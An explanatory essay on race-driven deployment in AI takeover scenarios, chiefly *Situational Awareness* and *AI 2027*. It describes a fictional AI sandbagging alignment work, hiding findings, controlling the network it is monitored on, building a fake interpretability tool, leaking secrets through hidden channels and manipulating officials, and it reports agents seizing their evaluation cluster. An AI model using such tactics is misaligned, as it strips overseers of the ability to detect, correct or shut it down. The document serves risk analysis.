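# Race-driven rapid deployment in AI takeover scenarios, 2024 to 2026

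## What these scenarios are and what "fast adoption" means in them

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeover scenarios are detailed accounts of how AI systems could permanently take control of humanity's future. Several of those published since 2024 share a plot. A company builds an AI that does most intellectual work better than people can, including designing its own successor. The AI's goals differ from those its developers intended, and it hides this. Some employees notice odd results, but a rival company or country is only months behind, and the people in charge decide that they would lose the lead if they stopped. They give the AI more work and more authority until they can no longer remove it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and then the US government, come to depend on such a system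 while a Chinese competitor is close behind.

In these scenarios, people willingly and quickly give the AI much of its power. Critics find this hard to believe because institutions usually take years to absorb a new technology. If the critics are right about institutions, the takeover might fail, come later, or happen without the institutions' help, depending on the details of the scenario and what "adoption" means in it.

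### One path, written out

A scenario of this kind follows a single path through the future, with dates and actors. Nobody assigns a probability to the whole path, and that probability falls quickly as steps are added, even when each step seems likely. Ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance, given the steps before them, leave about 35 per cent for the full story. The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, still aimed for accuracy and presented *AI 2027* as its best guess, though it had warned before publication that any forecast so specific would "inevitably be inaccurate". The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the result rigorously researched science fiction, which is a roughly accurate description of the form.

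Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then asked what would happen next and wrote each following period until they reached an ending. They repeatedly scrapped the draft and started over. They first finished the "race" ending, in which the company presses on, and then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. On the AI Futures Project's site for the scenario, they credit comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises.

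These exercises are role-playing games. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to fourteen people play for four hours, starting in a fictional April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that codes better than the company's best engineers and China has stolen a copy. Each player states what their actor does and what effect it has. If others object, they discuss it briefly and the facilitators make a ruling. The project drew on common outcomes of these games when it drafted endings. Players have included congressional staffers and researchers from the leading AI companies, so their sense of how officials would react is somewhat informative. But if a player says the Pentagon now uses the system, that becomes true in the game unless someone objects, with no procurement or budget process to delay it, so the games could easily make institutions look faster than they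 are.

The text's earlier predictions are also better supported than its later ones. Through 2026 it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Almost all of the government and military adoption comes after that point.

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coder was 2030. The dates have since moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further. All of its authors now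 expected that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows down, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

That update relies on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at about twice its historical pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes far shorter tasks than the *AI 2027* curve projects and the gap is widening. Both sets of numbers concern when a sufficiently capable AI will exist and are little help in predicting adoption, since a minister or a general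 could still turn it down.

Scenarios are mostly useful for testing whether a sequence of events is coherent. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project argues that writing a story out forces its author to say what happens next and to notice when a character acts against his own incentives for no reason. In one of its own drafts, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, realised that neither could verify the other's compliance with existing technology, and had to go back and add a crash programme to develop the tools. That draft was for a scenario about what governments should do, as is the group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2027* instead sets out what its authors thought would happen.

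A scenario can be coherent and still very unlikely, but vivid detail tends to blur the difference. People rate events as more probable when they can easily imagine them, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and the project concedes that its own writers are susceptible to it. It also names anchoring, the habit of judging everything afterwards by a first estimate, as perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), anchoring is more likely when planners work from one scenario. The usual remedy is to test a strategy against several different futures, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends for work on existential risk from AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios with structured feedback from outside experts.

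A scenario also doesn't show which of its details the outcome depends on. In *AI 2027*, the government embraces the AI within months. The story alone doesn't establish whether the takeover required that speed or whether the writers simply thought it was the most likely course.

### Misalignment, takeover and race pressure

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. In *AI 2027*, this happens through training. OpenBrain rewards its models for success at difficult tasks, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so the models learn to give answers that look good.

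A model can be misaligned without plotting against its developers. Agent-3, one of OpenBrain's models, flatters its users and covers up failures, but it is not working against the company. Its successor, Agent-4, is adversarially misaligned, meaning that it understands its goals differ from OpenBrain's and deliberately works against its developers while appearing loyal. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to adopt an AI, because cautious buyers normally learn about a product by trying it. Agent-4 can recognise most tests and behaves well in them, so a longer trial would not necessarily reveal more.

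AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans can no longer take back. A serious accident or a crime committed by an AI falls short of that. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, illustrates the difference with a real case. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and ended up controlling the cluster of computers that ran their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that a takeover attempt would look almost the same, except that these agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. He thinks the odds of takeover are roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is his own judgement, and Mother Jones notes that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

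The point of no return is the moment in a scenario after which humans could no longer stop the AI. It can come well before anyone sees a takeover. A government may keep holding meetings and signing orders for months after it has lost the practical ability to switch the system off.

Race pressure is the fear of losing to a rival company or country, used as a reason to develop or deploy AI sooner than caution would allow. It can enter a scenario in two places. Inside a company, people use it to argue against shutting down a system that staff already distrust. In a ministry or an army, people use it to argue for accepting a system that officials would otherwise have tested for years, or for dropping the "human in the loop" rule that a person must approve an AI's action before it takes effect.

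### Four things that "deployment" can mean

Adoption is the decision by a person or organisation to use an AI system, and it can take an afternoon. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society, including the changes in procedures, laws and organisations that make it useful. In *AI 2027*, for example, the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration. The department has adopted the AI by then, but diffusion has barely started.

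Writers on AI often use "deployment" for both, and for very different users. The term covers at least four kinds of adoption.

The least visible kind is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. This can happen before the system is released to others, or without any release. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, for commercial reasons. Researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in an AI company, and a system that can do that work helps to build the next one, so the leading company can pull further ahead. It then also has a motive to hold back public releases, to keep information from competitors. The primer mentions early signs, such as Google's use of AI to generate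 more than a quarter of its new code.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about actual practice. They think it plausible that companies run internal systems with fewer safeguards than public ones, but found no public evidence either way. They also examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and concluded that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reads the word more narrowly. It has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment and so tells the British government nothing. To close that gap, Stix and colleagues would have companies test for scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) before internal use and have a dedicated board oversee decisions about such use.

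In the AI Futures Project's race ending, OpenBrain deploys its model Agent-5 internally in November 2027 after some debate. The company does not have to persuade any customers, and the people who decide already know the system.

A month later, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress also have access to Agent-5. They can talk to it directly and soon do so for hours a day. Adoption here means use by a few senior officials. It requires almost no change in procedure, because an adviser needs no authority of its own and its influence depends on whose decisions it informs.

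Adoption by armed forces and industry requires much more. In the same story, in 2028, American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up the AI's entry into the military. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive ordinary regulation so that AI-run factories can be built quickly. The aim is a robot economy, in which AI-run factories, mines and robots can produce more of themselves with little human labour. Ordinary delays can slow this stage the most, because people have to pour concrete and train crews.

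The general public gets the strongest model last. OpenBrain sells a cheaper one, Agent-3-mini, from July 2027, but releases Agent-5 only in 2028, after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Public use can mislead as a measure of adoption because it is the part anyone can observe. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project thinks the public is already months behind the companies' internal capabilities, and expects the gap to grow once AI automates research. A survey of how many people or firms use AI measures use of the models on sale, and reveals little about what a developer runs in its own data centres or whom a defence minister consults.

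### Four questions to put to each scenario

With these distinctions the scenarios can be compared on the same points:

1. Who adopts the AI?
2. How long does that take?
3. Does the point of no return come before or after the adoption?
4. What could the AI do if people refused it?

Different people may adopt AI at different stages of a scenario, and a scenario that seems to be about a whole society may depend on decisions by a few dozen people. The speed of adoption has to be measured from a stated starting point. Saying that a model reaches the army six months after its first internal use is different from saying that a general signs off on it six months after his first briefing. Only the time that passes after a system exists shows how quickly institutions move.

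The third separates adoption that gives the AI its power from adoption that happens after the AI already has it. *AI 2027* names a month after which humans probably had no real chance of regaining control. If a text doesn't name such a point, readers have to infer it from what people in the story could still have done at each stage, for example whether they could have cut the power to the data centres and had any reason to.

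The fourth question is the hardest to answer from a scenario, because a story in which everyone agrees doesn't show what would have happened if someone had refused. The best evidence is then indirect. It comes from the abilities the AI has elsewhere in the plot, such as hacking or running copies of itself on stolen computers, and from the authors' notes on which plot events they think the story could do without.

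## Situational Awareness (2024): the race as a reason to give AI military roles

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a country cannot safely refuse a powerful AI. The fictional officials in *AI 2027*, published the following year, reason in much the same way. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put the series at 165 pages and warned that it relies on a lot of speculation and projection.

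### From automated research to military dominance

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI research is the most important job to automate, because it happens entirely on computers and needs no robots. A leading company employs a few hundred top researchers, and he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed.

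Situational Awareness estimates that better algorithms alone have made AI training about three times more efficient each year, which adds up to a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as people do, they would achieve that gain in one year. The essay compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released four years apart, but starting from a system already as good as an expert. The result would be superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than any human, perhaps less than a year after AGI.

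Aschenbrenner estimates that roughly a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, and he lists several things that could prevent even that. The automated researchers would have no extra computers for their experiments, which he considers the most important limit. Partial automation wouldn't help much. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly, the remaining 30 per cent would still limit the overall speed-up to a little over three times. His best guess is that automating the last parts of the job adds a couple of years, with the tenfold speed-up arriving by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

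*Situational Awareness* uses the history of nuclear weapons to explain why this second jump matters. The single bomb dropped on Hiroshima did roughly what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb multiplied that power a thousandfold.

*Situational Awareness*' chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how large a military advantage superintelligence could give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and attackers would normally want three to five times the manpower of dug-in defenders. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth,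 sensors and tank sights. He also cites Iran's more recent attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted "99%". He argues that a superintelligence could get through decades of military research so quickly that a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's.

He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those defenses.

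The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the work of turning research into military power. The coalition won with weapons that its forces had already bought and trained on, but a lead in research becomes a lead in war only after somebody builds the weapons and an army learns to use them. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out billions of drones, and concedes that unknown frictions could slow everything down. But he also suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive "even before being broadly deployed", through hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or new biological weapons. A small team could launch a cyberattack in an afternoon, without the thousands of decisions needed to re-equip an army, each made by people who can cause delay.

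### A government that arrives late and then hurries

In chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also favours it because he thinks startups cannot keep out Chinese spies and no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon.

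Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that the government is efficient. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939 about an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December. He saw the same pattern in the response to Covid. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP.

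Aschenbrenner responds to the objection that institutions are slow by arguing that they move quickly once they are frightened. His examples support this for spending money and issuing emergency orders, but they are weaker evidence that armed forces would quickly learn to depend on a new kind of system. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked largely apart from the rest of the military and delivered a bomb that modified aircraft could drop.

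### Why refusal would mean defeat

*Situational Awareness* argues only briefly for military integration. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to run many critical systems, including military ones, within a few years, because failing to integrate them would mean "complete dominance by adversaries". He expects promises to keep a human in the loop to be abandoned, like earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet. Elsewhere he predicts that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and that the country will have to reshape its forces within years. Military adoption is faster in *AI 2027*, where it takes months.

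*Situational Awareness* acknowledges that people would know little about the system they were integrating into the military. Developers currently steer models largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing the ones they rate highly. This works only while the raters can judge the work. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, a rater cannot tell whether the code contains a security backdoor. By the end of the jump to superintelligence, people would be like first graders supervising holders of several doctorates, and would depend on the system's account of what it was doing. *Situational Awareness* describes this as a problem of "handing off trust".

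Aschenbrenner says in passing that superintelligences might conspire to cut humans out, and that an extreme failure could look like a "robot rebellion", but he does not describe how a takeover would unfold or when it would become irreversible. He thinks misalignment is probably not the biggest risk from AI, and worries more about dictators, new weapons of mass destruction and war. He expects alignment to be solvable. In his plan, researchers would first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, using aids such as lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. Millions of copies of those systems would then work out how to align their successors.

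Aschenbrenner fears having to do the alignment work in about a year with China close behind. The series therefore provides a motive for rapid deployment. Later scenario writers kept the race and added a catastrophe by assuming that the hurried alignment work fails.

### Does a race to build AI imply a race to deploy it?

*Situational Awareness* recommends that a government racing to develop superintelligence try to delay using it in the field. The military would keep the system in an isolated environment, use it for research, and deploy only specific inventions, such as more limited autonomous weapons that people have better reason to trust. Aschenbrenner adds that circumstances will probably force more direct military use fairly quickly. His compromise would reduce the number of weapons under the AI's direct control, but people would still need to trust the AI, because inspectors would face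 the backdoor problem he describes with every weapon it designed.

Speed is the best reason to think that a race to develop AI would also push rivals to use it in war. *Situational Awareness* envisions AI systems and robots that act 10 to 100 or more times faster than people. If one side's drones react that fast, an opponent whose drones wait for an officer's approval loses, even if the officer's caution is sensible. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they agree that it would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. It could even lead states to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several countries have said they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automated launch, and think that weaker states losing ground might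 find automation appealing. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so each side would have to guess how far the other had gone.

However, an unreliable weapon endangers its owner. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety thresholds to speed adoption may put the US military at a disadvantage against China, because adversaries could exploit the weaknesses of AI models in defence systems and infrastructure. If so, a general who fears losing has a reason to keep testing. This is a good argument about faults that testing can find, but testing would not find the faults of a system like Agent-4, and each good trial would strengthen the case for fielding it.

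The United States and China may not be racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Washington has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and now allows Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government that believes its survival depends on staying ahead. But people only need to believe in a race to feel pressure from it, and Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of one could push China into joining.

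A race to develop AI makes its early military use more likely, but not necessary. The pressure to deploy early should be greatest where machines fight machines and seconds matter, as in air defence or cyberwarfare. It should be much weaker in planning and logistics, where a ministry could spend another six months testing a system without losing a war.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes a longer American lead as the remedy for the dangers of a race. He writes that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment and still be ahead, and could eventually offer China a deal from a position of strength. He dismisses an early treaty as fanciful, because either side could secretly resume work and gain a decisive edge within months. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism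 Forum, says that he does not adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not launching a preventive war and on the American government using its lead to improve safety. They see little concern for alignment in the current administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

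Their paper names three dangers in a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Loss of control arises mostly during development. A race leaves less time and money for alignment research, makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and rewards whoever drops the most precautions. They think a misaligned superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or hack into critical systems. The race could therefore lead to a takeover even if every defence ministry refused to use the AI.

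### The forecasts after two years

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had predicted, for example, that models would use more processing while producing their answers. He had also expected Washington to treat AI as a security matter and lock it down, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead.

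*Situational Awareness* predicts that the government project will start between late 2026 and 2028, so it is not yet overdue. There was little sign of it a year after the series appeared, when *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) still described AI development as mainly private, with minimal oversight. The leading American companies have not merged. Aschenbrenner thought that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, would help persuade the government to get involved. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no such project has followed.

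The language of the race spread much faster. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI before the end of 2024, and they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment has held up less well. He wanted developers to find every kind of failure in the laboratory before it occurred outside. Under his plan, they would rely on such tests to decide when a system was safe enough to leave isolation, including for military use. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can now often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive AI behaviour weakens the case for optimism.

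## AI 2027: how a misaligned AI gains trust in a company and a government

In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts slowly with OpenBrain's AI, even though it has a fast way to contract for it. The department uses an other transaction agreement, a flexible type of contract, with a high-priority rating. The contract covers cyber operations, data analysis and research. The AI Futures Project chose this arrangement to make the scenario concrete and is not at all confident that a real collaboration would take this form.

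A year later, the country's most powerful politicians and commanders talk to OpenBrain's newest model for hours every day. The model reaches them through a small group that already knows about the project, and very few people have to approve each step. Nothing in the story suggests that the Pentagon has become faster at buying software.

### A circle of about 250 people

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's research on better algorithms. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to keep using Agent-2 for the company's own research.

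Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. The AI Futures Project breaks these numbers down by role in a footnote. At OpenBrain, 140 people make the models more capable, 25 work on security, monitoring and control, 15 apply the company's safety policies, 10 are executives and 10 are alignment researchers. The officials include 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. The alignment researchers, whose main job is to make the AI's goals match the company's, make up one in 25 of the whole group.

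OpenBrain briefs the government in February because the executive branch is in effect the only body that could still stop it. AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President. Officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President considers nationalising the company, but his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, talk him out of it. He adds some security requirements to the Defense Department contract instead.

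Those requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The AI Futures Project imagines thieves copying about 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The theft convinces officials that they are in an arms race. Military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team in response, and by May everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance. While tightening security against Chinese spies, OpenBrain also sidelines or fires some staff, including people sympathetic to AI safety who it fears might become whistleblowers, and so loses some of the people most likely to object to its later decisions.

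By June, OpenBrain's managers take advice from Agent-3, the next model, on how to divide resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. Sensible organisations normally come to trust advisers this way, but Agent-3 is not plotting against anyone, so its record is poor evidence about a successor that is plotting.

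The government is still cautious in August. The President asks whether the AIs are really on America's side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. The armed forces have tried only older models, for data analysis and surveillance. OpenBrain tells him that its systems are fully obedient and extensively tested. Officials and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for its data centres, and a small group starts planning for an AI that goes rogue, which they consider unlikely. They worry much more about DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company, which is two months behind.

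### Agent-4 guards the company that should be guarding it

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, arrives in September. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does roughly a year's thinking every week. The copies also handle the company's cybersecurity. Some watch the network for suspicious traffic, others attack it to find weaknesses, and others fix the weaknesses found. OpenBrain has good reason to use Agent-4 this way, because it is the company's best hacker and Chinese spies have already stolen from the company once. But if staff needed to investigate Agent-4, they would have to do so on a network it controls.

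Copies of Agent-3 still check Agent-4's work and report to humans, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are. The AI Futures Project estimates that if OpenBrain uses 1 per cent of its computing power for monitoring, and each monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, the monitors can examine about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

A technical change in March also makes the monitors' work harder. Current models reason partly by writing notes to themselves in ordinary language, which people can read. Each word or word fragment in these notes, picked from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries only about 17 bits of information. From Agent-3 onwards, OpenBrain's models instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, which the scenario calls neuralese and which can carry over 1,000 times more. Humans can't read neuralese, and Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's version of it. The AI Futures Project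 concedes that the AIs that first automate AI research may still think mostly in honest English. In that case, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The later deceptions depend on the guess that AIs will switch to neuralese by then, at least as much as on any assumption that officials are gullible.

Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain rather than trying to escape, because an escaped copy would risk discovery, while a model that appears loyal gets more responsibility and the chance to design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, the company's written rules for its models, but Agent-4 plans to make it loyal to Agent-4.

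Agent-3 discovers part of this. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Probes that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Each result has an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to give false alarms. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead.

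The AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. Then there would be no memo to leak and no vote, and OpenBrain would carry on. A real company might therefore never get the chance to avoid a takeover that OpenBrain gets in the scenario.

### Six votes to four

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about misalignment, lost jobs and a private company having so much power. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when the company's employees protest.

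The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. To slow down without losing the lead, the United States would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

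In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate older copies of the model and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another when pressed for details. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal reasoning and was hiding the method. OpenBrain shuts it down.

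OpenBrain loses its lead after replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1, which speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent has caught up by December. To compensate, the President has OpenBrain take over most of its American rivals' computing power.

Leaders also come to rely on AI quickly in the slowdown ending. By February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions past a later model, Safer-3, and the President asks it for advice on geopolitics. This is only about two months after senior officials start relying on Agent-5 in the race ending, but researchers have had time to examine Safer-3. Any delay that protects people comes before officials adopt the AI, and researchers use that time to interrogate Agent-4.

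The scenario does not show that one vote could save everyone. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The AI Futures Project thinks voting to slow down is the better choice, but it does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

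Critics have also questioned whether the government would behave like this. In the online discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one commenter called the President's deference to tech leaders "wild speculation" about a hugely important decision. Another replied that a forecast can only be the best guess available. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* made almost the opposite complaint, that the executive branch shows implausible foresight, but admitted that anger about American tariffs might be affecting this judgement. A less attentive White House might never set up the committee, which would leave OpenBrain's executives free to keep Agent-4 running without asking any officials.

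The assumption that one company is clearly ahead is easier to challenge. Harms thinks it is very wrong, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together and researchers spread knowledge between them when they change jobs or talk at parties. One of the scenario's writers conceded in the same discussion that the race is closer than he had realised, though he still expects that in a few years one company will lead by a couple of months. *AI 2027 Response*, a forum post, adds that the other large American companies also have political influence, which would complicate nationalisation.

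If several American companies have equally capable AI, a committee that controls only OpenBrain can't slow the others, which gives its members another reason to vote for speed. But the other companies would also have models good enough to help investigate Agent-4. Those models would be useful only if they were trustworthy, and their developers would be under the same pressure to hurry.

### How Agent-5 earns trust

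After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is as disloyal as before but more careful. It can do most of its secret work in the open, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very similar to research on making Agent-5 follow the Spec. About ten human alignment researchers are trying to keep up with 300,000 copies of Agent-4. They send more urgent memos, which the company ignores.

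Agent-5's only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys it internally in November and runs 400,000 copies. The company still uses older models as monitors, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and managers struggle to justify paying more for a less capable AI. Agent-2 therefore does most of the monitoring, within a system that Agent-5 largely designed.

Agent-5 can read the company's messages and emails, so it learns what would alarm or reassure the Oversight Committee and lets the committee see only reassuring evidence. In the AI Futures Project's example, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test case but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Even a committee member who distrusts an AI's charm and insists on hard evidence would get a reassuring result. Anyone who suspects a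 trick would have to argue that a tool that passed every test is wrong about Agent-5, and would sound like a conspiracy theorist.

Agent-5 also shows the committee that, with more autonomy, it could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop profitable products and lobby the government for OpenBrain. With the military's cooperation, it could design weapons and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas, but leaves the monitoring system in place.

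AI 2027 says the committee isn't particularly hard to persuade. It had decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind. But by the story's dates, the vote was only a few weeks earlier. Those weeks without an accident are very little evidence of safety, especially since Agent-5 has every reason to avoid one.

DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and the General Secretary's own researchers have made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause, which could remove the main argument for hurrying. Most Americans favour negotiations, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them. In October, OpenBrain's leaders had argued that the United States could not slow down because China was too close, but now they treat the larger American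 lead as a reason to continue.

In December, senior officials, commanders and members of Congress get expensive, restricted access to Agent-5. For classified work, they use separate groups of copies on secure computers, but Agent-5 has built hidden channels for passing useful secrets back to the other copies. In an actual government, deployment for classified work would be among the easiest steps to delay, because security officials would want to inspect the computers first.

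Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who do. Colleagues call them Luddites if they object on principle and dinosaurs if they have more ordinary reasons. Officials now feel race pressure in their own careers, apart from any concern about China. Agent-5 starts to arrange favours between its users, for example by mentioning that another senator is interested in the same issue and might cooperate. Within a few months, it will know everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government, and most senior officials will trust its advice.

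### How much depends on persuasion

AI 2027 doesn't rely on "superpersuasion", the ability to convince anybody of anything, to explain how Agent-5 wins over the government. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project explains that it thinks a superintelligence may be capable of this, but isn't sure that it would work even on a typical individual. Agent-5 instead uses ordinary office politics and lobbying, with the advantage that its advice is better and faster than any human lobbyist's. It reinforces many important people's existing belief that the AI is safe. These people also have elections, jobs and China to think about.

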